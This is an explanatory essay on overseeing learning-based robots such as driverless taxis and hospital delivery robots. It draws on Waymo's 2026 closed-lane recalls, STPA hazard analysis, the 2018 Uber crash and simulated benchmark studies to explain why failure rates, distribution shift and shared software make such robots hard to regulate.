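# Governing robots that learn and work inside social and infrastructural systems

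## What learning-based robots are and why ordinary oversight does not fit them

A learning-based robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world and learns at least some of its behaviour from data. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind. Others move goods through warehouses and hospitals, patrol shopping centres or help in homes. Governing these robots means deciding whether they may operate, on what conditions, who monitors them and who can stop them. Governments and companies already do this for lifts, aircraft and factory machinery, but their methods rest on assumptions that hold less well for machines trained on data.

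An engineer programs an industrial arm to follow a fixed path, and the arm welds the same seam at the same point all day, usually behind a fence. If a car body arrives ten centimetres out of place, the arm follows the same path and misses the seam. An inspector can read the program, measure the arm's reach and check that the fence stands outside it. A robot that has to find its way among people cannot work from a fixed path. In *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues similarly distinguish automated systems, which follow prescriptive rules without deviation, from autonomous robots, which make some decisions themselves. Researchers often call learning-based robots "embodied AI", a label that Perlo, Robey and colleagues concede in *Embodied AI* (2025) is partly a marketing device.

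### How training produces behaviour

Engineers can write some of a robot's behaviour by hand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots* (Vallor and Bekey, 2017) gives the example of a rule that switches on a car's turn signal 75 metres before a right turn. But road situations are too numerous and too ambiguous to list, so engineers train a model instead. In Vallor and Bekey's account, a neural network takes in numbers that represent road conditions, speed, position and destination, passes them through intermediate layers, and outputs numbers for steering and pressure on the accelerator. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights on the connections between layers over many runs, until the outputs come close to what a well-driven car would do. Training begins in simulation and moves to a physical car in controlled tests, and some fine-tuning may follow on public roads.

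The result is a learned controller, a trained model that turns sensor readings into actions. A newer kind, the vision-language-action model, takes images and a verbal instruction and produces robot movements. It predicts these movements step by step, the same way a chatbot generates text.

Robots differ in how much of their software is learned. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project in 2009, at first relied on many specialised models, including one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one large foundation model behind three parts: a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates the Driver's performance. Waymo still argues that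 competitors take on extra risk by relying on a single "end-to-end" AI system.

The timing of a robot's learning matters a good deal to anyone overseeing it. Some developers permanently freeze the model's weights before use. Others keep the weights fixed while the robots work, but collect data from the fleet (all the robots running the same software), train a new version and send it to every machine. In continual learning, the weights change while the robot works.

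Most learned controllers are still frozen when they go into use, and driverless taxis get periodic updates. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a readiness review, with twelve acceptance criteria, that comes before any safety-relevant software update. When the company writes in the same document that its driving system "is constantly learning", it is referring to its development process, not to continual learning in the cars. Continual learning is mainly a research subject, though it is getting closer to use. The system in AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* pools the robots' own attempts with the corrections people make to them, updates one shared model and sends it back to the fleet. Open-ended learning, in which a robot finds its own goals to practise, is further from use. Van Lier and colleagues, who study it, say it remains remote from what applied robotics requires.

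### A closed lane and a blocked corridor

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Six similar events had occurred in Phoenix in April. Waymo reported them to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo said there that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It recalled 3,871 driving systems by sending new software to cars it already owned. The update began on 16 June and had reached every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

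On 5 November, three more Waymo cars entered an active closure, this time on Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Six days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the company's permit, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars' "recurring incursions" into construction zones posed an imminent hazard (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit near the Route 101 site (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). By 21 November, Waymo had issued another recall (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026).

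A driverless taxi that meets a closed lane is a good test of oversight because the task looks so ordinary. To check whether what we learn from the taxi applies elsewhere, we can also consider a hypothetical wheeled robot that carries medicines through a hospital, or bins through a warehouse, and comes to a corridor that staff have taped off.

Such a check is needed because road vehicles supply most of the public record, partly because manufacturers must report safety recalls. NHTSA (2026) told Waymo in its acknowledgement letter that it was making the recall information public. Incidents on streets also have many witnesses. A driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and the clip spread widely before the DMV's order became known. When a hospital robot rolls through the tape, only a few employees see it on private premises, and if nobody is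 hurt, the event may leave no more than an internal note. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of more industrial injuries after AI-controlled robots arrived, so the scarcity of public reports about indoor robots is poor evidence that they are safe.

### What "autonomous" means

People who argue about autonomous robots often mean different things by "autonomous." In the simplest sense, an autonomous robot can choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one, as a driverless taxi clearly can. Wheeler's *Autonomy* treats this as a mild sense of the word, in which people cede a significant degree of control to a machine within its domain of operation.

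A robot may also acquire behaviour that its designers did not write. Wheeler draws on the philosopher Margaret Boden's idea that a machine is more autonomous the more its own past experience, rather than its initial programming, has shaped the mechanisms that direct it. On Boden's account, two initially identical machines will come to respond differently if their histories differ. A fleet of self-driving taxis fits this description only partly. The cars' behaviour comes from experience, but the developer pools that experience and gives every car the same controller, so the cars do not develop different behaviour. A driverless underground train, by contrast, can run without step-by-step direction while doing only what its designers wrote.

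The word also suggests independence from people and infrastructure, which deployed robots usually lack. Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, calls both "self-driving" and "autonomous" misnomers. Waymo's remedy for the closed lanes, for example, combined new software with better advance identification of planned construction zones and more capacity for remote assistance from people.

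### What ordinary oversight takes for granted

Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, describes current safety engineering practice as restricted to deterministic systems in well-defined settings, usually with a human operator as the last resort. His examples are DO-178C, a standard for aviation software, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. Regulators who rely on this practice need an operator they can address rules to, a product they can inspect and a design from which they can predict behaviour.

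Autonomy weakens the assumption that a robot has an identifiable operator. Traffic law applies to a driver, who sees the cones and either stops or pays a fine, but no person chose to steer seven cars through the cones on 18 May. The people who made decisions about the event were members of a company committee that met the next day. Adding a human supervisor does not always restore an operator, because driving may leave no time to intervene. Vallor and Bekey note that an oncologist can take time to check a diagnostic program's advice, but they doubt that a person can feasibly supervise a car in real time. The hospital robot moves slowly enough for a nurse to step in, so the assumption holds better there, provided the nurse knows that this is part of the job. The company behind the taxis is at least easy to identify, since Waymo owns every affected vehicle. Whether anyone can fairly be held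 responsible for an act that nobody chose is a separate dispute, known as the responsibility gap.

Robots that learn from data are hard to inspect. An inspector can measure a car's brake disc but cannot tell from the weights of its neural network how the car will respond to a line of cones. Stilgoe, drawing on the sociologist Jenna Burrell, gives three sources of this opacity. Companies keep their algorithms secret because they are worth money, the systems become too complex even for the people who built them, and using them on large datasets makes them more complex still. When Google's image software labelled black people as gorillas, the company's engineers could not pinpoint the fault.

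Regulators must also decide what to inspect. Stilgoe recalls that US regulators judged genetically modified crops by the finished product, while Europeans more often looked at the process behind it. Inspecting only the product is hard to sustain for a learned controller, because much of what determines its behaviour was never in the vehicle. Someone who took a Waymo car apart would find neither the driving data nor the Simulator and the Critic that shaped the controller. The product also changes over time. Some of the recalled systems dated from March 2022, and all of them behaved differently by the end of June 2026, so an approval granted in May described software that was no longer running.

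Finally, unpredictability makes it hard to tell from a robot's design how it will behave. A frozen network will normally give the same output every time it gets the same input, but nobody can list all the inputs a road will supply, and an assessor has no written rule for working out what the network will do with a new one. Vallor and Bekey call unforeseen outputs "a rare but virtually ineradicable possibility", even in systems that outperform people on average. Their example is IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" in a category about US cities.

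Waymo did not state in the filing whether the misplaced priority in the closed-lane case came from training or from a rule that somebody wrote. If an engineer wrote it, this part of the failure was an ordinary design error that a reviewer with access to the code might have caught, whereas a priority learned in training would not appear as a line of code. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the regulator's public file, which shows how little they can inspect.

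### Whether any of this is new

A sceptic will reply that complex machines have always surprised their makers, and Stilgoe's own sources support this. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that nuclear power stations were inherently dangerous. Brian Wynne argued in 1988 that technology in general is unruly, because new rules emerge as it is used and it does not simply follow the ones it was given. Perrow also held that air travel, despite its complexity, was unusually well placed to pursue safety, which Stilgoe attributes to its emphasis on learning from accidents. The sceptic would conclude that if aviation could manage surprises, robots need the same institutions and no special theory.

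Much of this is right, and it shows that unpredictability alone does not put a machine beyond regulation. Seven cars could also make the same mistake on one day in any fleet with shared software, whether or not it learns. Learning does change what investigators can find out afterwards. Stilgoe reads machine learning as a literal case of Wynne's rule-making, in which engineers hand over the writing of rules because they cannot write enough of them, and the resulting system can no longer account for what it does. When a conventional machine fails, investigators can compare what happened with a specification, but the specification for learned behaviour is deliberately incomplete. They can still establish that the car went through the cones, and often under what conditions, but the only available reason may be a statistical tendency in a model that the developer has since replaced.

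For frozen and periodically updated robots, this looks like a difference of degree, large enough to require other kinds of evidence but one that existing institutions could handle. Continual learning would be a bigger break, because the robot would keep changing after it passed its test. Van Lier and colleagues go further, arguing that designers of open-ended learners face outright unknowns, which evidence-based methods cannot handle. That argument barely applies to the robot taxis and delivery robots now in service, because their makers fix their tasks in advance.

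### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing makes oversight harder. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is easiest to control, too little is known about its harms to justify intervention, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this early ignorance to effects that become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build other arrangements around it.

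Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they use Collingridge's answers to it. He recommended making reversible decisions (he called this corrigibility), keeping several technical options open, and building systems whose performance suffers little from error.

Software updates do not remove the dilemma, because a company can change a fleet's behaviour faster than it learns what needs changing. Waymo changed the behaviour of its whole freeway fleet in two weeks, but less than five months later its cars were again inside a closed construction zone. The DMV treated this as the same problem recurring despite the earlier corrections. It could reversibly withdraw freeways from the permit and leave city streets in it, and Waymo's surface-street rides continued as before. A hospital that has dismissed its porters and rebuilt its supply rounds around robots has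 no such partial measure unless somebody planned for one. The time to plan for it is before the first robot arrives, when the hospital knows least about what could go wrong.

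## Mapping the people and infrastructure a robot depends on

A hospital needs to know what its first robot will rely on, from the lifts to the porter who clears a blocked corridor, if it wants a fallback ready before the robot arrives. A regulator who permits driverless taxis has the same problem on a larger scale. Neither can oversee everything the machine interacts with, so each has to decide which people and infrastructure to count as part of the system and which to treat as its surroundings.

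The boundary of a system depends partly on who is analysing it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) calls a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advises designers to include the parts over which they have some control. At a nuclear power plant, for example, engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the distance to the nearest city, but they can control the release of radioactive material, so the analysis concentrates on the release. A regulator that follows the same rule will draw a different boundary, because it cannot rewrite the driving software but can refuse a permit until the company has agreed on a procedure with the highway authority.

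### What developers say their cars depend on

In *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) studied what self-driving cars depend on through about 50 anonymous interviews, held from 2019 to 2021. Sixteen interviewees worked in research and development at self-driving companies, eleven were academic technologists and six came from car manufacturers. The rest included other academics and policymakers. The interviewers first asked what people expected of the technology, then how it related to users, infrastructure, regulators and the public. Tennant and Stilgoe call these relations "attachments", a term from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who used it for the obligations to people, objects and institutions that define a thing.

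Some attachments are inside the car. Most developers relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and on detailed maps made in advance. One interviewee described how a windstorm could tilt a traffic light so that it no longer matched the map, and the car would stop and stay stuck. On the road, software trained on white lines can fail where the lines are obscured. Developers disagreed about whether traffic lights should transmit their colour by radio, partly because a connected car is easier to hack. Beyond the road, the cars depended on investors, public tolerance of accidents and a good deal of hidden labour, including a team of 100 people in India who labelled lidar data for maps.

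Some developers hoped to overcome these attachments with more data ("brute force"), so that nothing outside the car would have to change. Others accepted them as limits and planned to "solve the world one place at a time", mapping a district and staying inside it. Others wanted to simplify the surroundings, for example with protected crossings or roads closed to pedestrians. A regulator should find out which approach a company is taking, because a company that needs simpler streets is in effect asking the city to supply part of its product.

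The study is better evidence of which dependencies developers recognised than of how much each one matters. Interviewees acknowledged many of them only when prompted. The interviews also predate today's large driverless services, which may rely less on some of these dependencies. But Waymo's 2026 remedy for its closed-lane incidents still involved two of them, current knowledge of the road and help from remote staff.

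Tennant and Stilgoe conclude that it is more useful for regulators to ask where a vehicle will work and what conditions must hold there than when autonomy will arrive. They point out that a street can have a parade one day and construction the next. An operating domain defined only by streets and weather would therefore still include a freeway lane on the night a crew closes it.

### Safety as a control problem

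A list of the people and infrastructure a robot depends on does not show how they could combine to hurt someone. Traditional hazard analysis is little help here, because it splits a machine into components, estimates how often each will fail and combines the results. That method works for a tank that corrodes, weakens and bursts, but it works badly when components cause a problem without failing. Leveson and Thomas report such a case from Washington State, where a car-hire firm had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices worked as designed, but the movement of the ferries triggered them in parked cars, and the ferry system stood still until tow trucks had pulled the cars ashore. A presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, labels this category "unsafe but not unreliable".

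Nancy Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as keeping a system's behaviour within set limits. Component failure is only one way a system can exceed those limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method built on this model, has four steps.

The analyst first identifies the losses that the people involved want to prevent, which at a closed lane include injury to a road worker, a passenger or another driver. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A taxi in a closed lane is a hazard even when the lane is empty, whereas a brake failure is only a possible cause of a hazard. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the taxi must stay out of closed lanes. Standing still in fast traffic is another hazard, so the taxi must also avoid doing that. The two constraints conflict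 when the software detects the cones late. An analyst who wrote down only the first constraint might approve a taxi that stops suddenly in front of a lorry.

The next step is to draw the control structure. A controller, human or machine, sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the result. It chooses commands on the basis of a "process model", its working picture of the situation. An arrow on the diagram means only that a channel exists, since people may ignore a command and feedback may be wrong. A simplified structure for the closed lane could contain these parts:

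| Part | Command or information it gives | Feedback it needs | How it could contribute to a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway authority | Approves the closure and publishes its times | Word from the crew that work has started, moved or ended | Publishes planned times as if they were actual times |
| Road crew | Closes the lane with cones and signs | Sight of whether approaching vehicles are moving over | Leaves a gap wide enough for a car |
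| Police officer | Stops traffic or waves it past | A sign that the taxi has registered the gesture | Waves the taxi on while workers are in its path |
| Map supplier | Sends the lane's status to the fleet | Reports from crews or cars that the map is wrong | Sends the closure late |
| Remote staff | Advise a taxi that cannot proceed | Live video and the true state of the closure | Approve a path between the cones |
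| Driving software | Steers, brakes and changes lane | Camera, lidar and map data | Changes lane too late |

Drawing the structure can expose a flaw before any further analysis. For instance, it may show that the officer cannot tell whether an empty car has registered a raised hand.

The analyst then checks each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For example, the software may fail to command a lane change as the taxi's lane closes, or may command one when the neighbouring lane is the closed one. It may give the command too late, after the cones have narrowed the road, or stop the manoeuvre too soon and leave the taxi straddling two lanes. Each entry has to state the context, because a lane change is dangerous only in some circumstances. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) uses the same four checks for vehicles that coordinate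 their driving.

Finally, the analyst works backwards to find why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might have no effect. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft lander. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors reported a touchdown, and the software shut off the thrusters in mid-air. The sensors and software had worked as designed, but the software's process model, its representation of the lander's state, was wrong.

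### A closure in which nothing breaks

The same thing could happen on the freeway. Suppose a crew has a permit to close a lane at 10 p.m., or up to an hour earlier if traffic is light. It starts at 9:30. The map supplier updates the fleet's map from the published schedule, as its contract requires, so the map still shows the lane as open. The crew leaves a gap in the cones for its own trucks, as its manual allows.

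As a taxi approaches, its cameras detect the cones, but the map shows an open lane. The software slows the taxi and requests help, as its rule for such conflicts requires. A remote worker looks at the video and the same map, assumes the cones are left over from an earlier job, and approves a path through the gap, as the company's procedure permits. The taxi drives through without touching anything and is now among the workers.

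The crew had no channel for reporting its early start, and the remote worker's check relied on the same outdated map as the car. Nobody broke a rule, and testing any single part would have found nothing wrong. The remedies are constraints on the connections between the parts. For example, the crew's actual start time must reach the fleet, and remote staff must not approve a path through cones until they have spoken to someone on site.

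This scenario is invented and shows only that such a hazard is possible. STPA is a worst-case method and does not estimate how often a hazard will occur, so a regulator cannot use it alone to decide whether a service is safe enough. And since analysts cannot inspect a learned controller's decision rule, they can use STPA to list situations to test but not to predict how the robot will behave in them.

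### The taped-off corridor

The hospital example has fewer parts: a cleaner who tapes off a wet corridor, a robot carrying medicines, dispatch software that assigns its trips, and a nurse who receives its requests for help. The losses to prevent include a fall and a late dose. Suppose the robot stops at the tape and requests help. The software alerts the nearest nurse, who is treating a patient and rightly carries on. The medicine arrives an hour late, even though each person and machine worked as intended, because there is no rule for passing the request to someone else.

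*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that such gaps matter, using a robot in closer contact with patients. The team analysed MammoBot, a prototype whose two arms hold a patient in position during a breast X-ray. They combined STPA with a method that looks for missing, early, late or wrong steps in a process. Many of the hazards came from timing and misreading, such as a radiographer triggering the X-ray before the patient's posture is stable. The team responded with constraints that block movement or exposure until someone has completed the required checks. Because the hazards are hypothetical, the machine was tested in a laboratory, and the team applied STPA only to human actions, the results cannot show what share of real accidents would start this way.

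Hospital maps are also hard to reuse. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) describes a study by Mutlu and Forlizzi in which one hospital unit welcomed a delivery robot and another resented the same model, depending on workload and interruptions. It also cites a seven-month study on a nuclear medicine ward, where a robot and a communication app had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) warns against transferring results to a hospital without a comparable workflow. A hospital should expect to redraw its map for each ward, while a freeway regulator can probably reuse much of one map across a state.

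### What a control diagram can miss

The closed-lane diagram includes a remote worker but gives no hint of why that worker might be tired or in a hurry. In principle STAMP covers organisations and culture too, but an analyst has to think of putting them in. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, offers a prompt for doing so. He coded 48 public documents about the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. He sorted the causes into five domains, whose initials give the framework its name, SOTEC:

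- Structural risks come from the way parts depend on each other. When the software kept reclassifying Herzberg, it lost the record of her movement and could not predict her path.
- Organisational risks come from how people arrange and supervise the work. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- Technological risks come from the machine's own capabilities and limits. The software delayed emergency action by one second to avoid braking for false alarms.
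- Epistemic risks come from gaps in knowledge. Several near misses reportedly went unreviewed for days.
- Cultural risks come from shared values and habits. Staff had no authority to halt testing over a safety concern.

An STPA diagram could include the one-second delay, but it would be less likely to include the reported target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, which Macrae connects to the effort to reduce hard braking. Macrae's framework is based on a single crash, though, and much of its cultural evidence comes from press reports. He calls it provisional, and it is more useful as a set of questions than as a finding about robots in general.

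The structural domain draws on Perrow, who considered catastrophic accidents inevitable, or "normal", in systems with both high interactive complexity and tight coupling. In Macrae's summary, interactive complexity means that many parts affect each other unpredictably, and tight coupling means that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it.

Perrow is more pessimistic than Leveson about whether analysts can identify the dangerous interactions beforehand. Using STPA is worthwhile only if a systematic search finds enough of them to justify the effort. If Perrow is right, analysts will always miss some, and it is better to build in slack, meaning time and space in which people can catch an error. By this measure, the hospital robot is safer than the taxi because it can usually stop and wait. Shared software and maps tighten the coupling in both settings, since one wrong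 entry can reach every machine at once.

### Who adapts to whom

People can also simplify a system by changing the place where the robot works. Marres (2020), in *Co-existence or displacement*, observed British street trials of driverless vehicles in Greenwich, Milton Keynes and Coventry between 2016 and 2018. One project's lead engineer had described the aim as getting the vehicles to "learn how to get along with city transport". Marres found that organisers had mostly cleared other street users out of the vehicles' way. In Coventry the cars used a fenced-off stretch of road. In Milton Keynes a marshal asked her to move aside for a pod, and when she asked about its pedestrian detection, he explained that it was carrying notable guests. Cyclists in Greenwich complained that a shuttle had taken over their riverside lane.

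Marres concludes that the trials tested the technology but not society, because nobody examined how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles might share a street. She and her colleagues tried an alternative in a driving simulator, where participants attached public concerns collected from Twitter to the car and its surroundings. The exercise brought out worries such as the stigma of a sign announcing an old lady on board, though it hardly tested how people would share a real street.

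The organisers can reasonably defend using fences and marshals, since a cautious regulator would want them around an immature vehicle. But these precautions are then part of the system being tested, so the trial provides little evidence about a service that runs without marshals. A permit based on such a trial should require either marshals or new evidence.

Adaptation also costs money, and often the robot's maker does not pay. In *Seeing Like a Tesla* (2017), Stilgoe recalls a Volvo executive who told the mayor of Los Angeles, "You need to paint the bloody roads here!" after a prototype lost the lane markings. Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022), in *The politics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that regulators should ask who wins, who loses, who decides and who pays for each such change. Public money may be well spent on fresh paint and protected crossings because they help people who never use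 a driverless taxi, but a cyclist who loses a lane to a shuttle gets nothing in return. In the hospital, the nurse spends time answering the robot's requests, and the robot's price is unlikely to include that time.

### Where to draw the line

There is a good case for drawing the boundary narrowly, around the robot and its maker, because an inspector can test a product and a court can hold a company to its duties. If the boundary takes in the whole city, every party can blame another, as the Volvo executive blamed the road markings. Few regulators have authority over vehicle software, road crews and map suppliers together, and an analysis that includes everything may never be finished.

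The case for a wide boundary is that hazards like the early closure arise from interactions between the parts, so no product test will find them. A narrow boundary also leaves out the burdens that robots place on other people.

An overseer can accept both arguments because they concern different tasks. It can include many people and systems in the map, since a map only has to show what matters, and then assign duties narrowly, with a named party responsible for each connection. For example, the taxi company might have to prove that it receives the crew's actual start times, without becoming responsible for the cones. If a necessary party refuses to take part, this approach will not work, and the company has to show that its cars can operate without that party's help or keep them off the roads where they cannot.

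Some signs suggest that an overseer has drawn the map's boundary too tightly. Investigators may find that every component met its specification, or a company may fix a problem by changing something missing from its safety documents. The same robot may do well in one building and badly in the next. The easiest sign to miss is work left off the map, such as a nurse freeing a stuck robot twice a shift.

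## Finding out where learned behaviour is unpredictable

Once an overseer has mapped the people and infrastructure around a robot, someone has to test the robot in the situations the map suggests and count the results. How useful the counts are depends on what is unpredictable.

A motor insurer can forecast the number of claims well enough to set a premium, even though it cannot tell which of its customers will crash next year. Similarly, a hospital may not know whether its delivery robot will pass a parked trolley on the left, pass it on the right or get stuck behind it. But if the robot gets stuck on two trips in every hundred, month after month, the hospital can assign someone to free it. People can tolerate not knowing a robot's next action if they know its failure rate and the rate is low enough. Not knowing the failure rate is worse, because staffing, insurance and permits all depend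 on it.

A learned controller's individual actions can be unpredictable even when rates measured over many trials are steady. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested six models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. For each of the three models that choose their movements partly at random, they reran 8,400 trials with new random numbers. The share of cases in which a combination of changes to the scene produced a new failure, or removed one, changed by less than three percentage points.

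A failure rate measured in a test predicts later failures well only while the robot keeps meeting the same mix of situations as in the test and its failures stay roughly independent. Distribution shift changes the mix, and so do people who adapt to the robot. Compounding errors and shared software make failures depend on one another.

### Situations missing from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. It can change the robot's failure rate even if the robot stays the same. Suppose a hospital robot fails on 1% of trips through open corridors and 40% of trips that meet a taped-off one. If one trip in a thousand meets tape, the overall failure rate is about 1.04%, and a tester who runs 500 trips may see no tape. If building work then puts tape in the way of one trip in ten, the rate rises to 4.9%.

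The shift can also come from the robot's own body. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the LIBERO tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and setup: they moved cameras, introduced calibration errors, altered the strength of motor commands and wore down the gripper pads. They tested nine vision-language-action models in 881,500 simulated trials. The eight models tested on every set of tasks succeeded 93% of the time with the original setup, 77% at the middle level of change and 51% at the highest. The smallest changes lowered success by less than two percentage points, so ordinary wear may do little harm at first. Moving the main camera lowered success more than any other change, so a knock that moves a camera is more serious.

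### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a robot gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps is 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99% reliability per step for a robot that fails about four in ten 50-step tasks.

Real robots can do better than this formula predicts, because a robot that drops a bowl may pick it up again. They can also do worse, because one mistake can make the next more likely. This is a known weakness of behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded demonstrations. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that even a small error can take the robot into a state the demonstrations never covered, where it makes a larger error and moves even further from them.

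*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case the loss grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length quadruples the loss. If the robot has a small chance ε of a mistake at each of *H* steps, its chance of making at least one is about ε*H*. If it cannot recover, it may perform badly for up to *H* more steps, so the expected loss can approach ε*H*².

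*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies. One is to have the model commit to several movements at a time. The other is to deliberately record demonstrations that stray from the ideal path, so that the data include recoveries.

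These proofs concern worst cases, and a robot that can stop safely and start again avoids much of the problem. Still, all eight models that Cui and colleagues ran on the full set of tasks scored lower on the long tasks than on the rest, by 5 to 18 percentage points at the middle level of change. Testers should run whole tasks, because scores for single steps don't measure whether the robot recovers from its mistakes.

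### People who adjust to the robot

People learn how a robot behaves and change their own behaviour in response. If hospital staff notice that the delivery robot always stops at tape, they might use tape to keep it out of a busy corridor, or to park it while they clean. The robot would then meet tape in doorways and beside lifts, where nobody tested it. Drivers who learn that a driverless taxi always gives way may cut in front of it more often. The taxi would brake as it did in the tests, but it would have to brake hard far more often, with other cars close behind.

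Adaptation can also help, for instance when porters learn to leave the robot room to pass. Either way, a failure rate from the first week may not hold in the sixth month. A short trial cannot detect this change, and neither can a trial in which marshals keep the public away, as in some of the British street trials. Simulated tabletop tasks such as LIBERO have no bystanders. The only way to detect it is to leave the robot among the same people long enough for them to adapt, and to keep measuring the failure rate.

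### One fault in every robot

A fleet of 1,000 robots, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day, averages one failure a day. If the failures are independent, more than five robots fail on the same day only about once in four or five years. If all the failures come from one shared fault, the whole fleet fails at once, about once every 1,000 days on average. A hospital or city that planned for one failure a day could not cope with 1,000.

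Real fleets fall in between, because robots with the same software still meet different situations. Seven Waymo cars drove through cones on one day in May 2026, while the rest of the fleet did not. Shared software also limits what a large test can prove. A hundred identical robots each making one trip down the same corridor provide about as much evidence as one robot making a hundred trips.

Buying robots from several suppliers may help less than it seems. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models in 270 simulated scenes. In 27 of those scenes, no model succeeded even once in the first round of trials. Some of those 27 may just be hard, but all the models had also learned from the same LIBERO training tasks, and models with the same gaps in their data can fail in the same situations.

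### Why examining the model does not settle the question

Inspecting the model does not let an overseer avoid this counting. With access to the weights, an engineer can calculate the output for any one camera image, but each movement changes what the camera sees next. To find out whether the robot will complete a task, the engineer has to calculate one movement after another until the task ends, which amounts to running a test.

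A description of the model's inputs can also be misleading, because it does not show which inputs affect behaviour. The models in Cui and colleagues' study receive a continuous report of the arm's position. When the researchers completely corrupted that report for one model, OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate on one set of tasks stayed at 97%. The model was apparently locating the arm through the cameras.

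Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result in *Colosseum V2*. They trained ACT, a small model, from scratch to take verbal instructions. It completed its tasks about as often with the correct instruction as with no instruction, random words or the instruction for a different task. They suspect that the instruction has no influence on what ACT does. Someone who read the specification would have concluded that an operator could redirect this robot by telling it to do something else.

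Inspection is still useful for deciding what to test. Most of the models in *LIBERO-RIG* output small adjustments to the arm's position, and calibration errors in these can add up. X-VLA instead outputs the position the arm should reach, so it can keep correcting itself. It lost less than one percentage point when the calibration was wrong, while the other models lost between 19 and 38. An engineer could have guessed this from the design, but would have needed the trials to confirm it.

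Training data are often even less open to inspection than weights. Xiao and colleagues could not fully verify what data their twelve models had been trained on before release, so they could not rule out that some of the data included tasks like those in the test. If so, the test overstated how well these models handle new situations.

### Three simulated experiments

Three studies from 2026, all done only in simulation, show how much success can depend on conditions. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on long household tasks. Xiao and colleagues applied combinations of changes to all twelve of their models. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) also measured how the robot arm moved when it succeeded.

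| Study | Models and tasks | Changes | Trials | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GR00T N1.5 on four kitchen tasks, such as washing lettuce | Light, camera angle, starting position or blur, one at a time | 1,040 | 74% | At the strongest level: light 71%, camera 60%, starting position 48%, blur 0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Twelve models in 270 scenes | Combinations of two, four or eight changes | 50 per model and scene, or 486,000 with changes | 22% on average | On average, models kept 16.5%, 8.5% and 2.9% of their original success |
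| Higham and colleagues | π0.5 and VLANeXt on four sets of tabletop tasks, OpenVLA-OFT on one | Seven kinds, including camera, lighting and wording, one at a time | About 41,500 with changes | 88% to 100% | 68% to 91%, averaged over the changes |

Wang and colleagues screened 16 tasks and kept the four on which the model succeeded at least 12 times in 20, so the 74% does not measure its general household ability. They also tried two other models, which succeeded once and twice in 40 unchanged trials, too rarely to measure how much the changes reduced their success.

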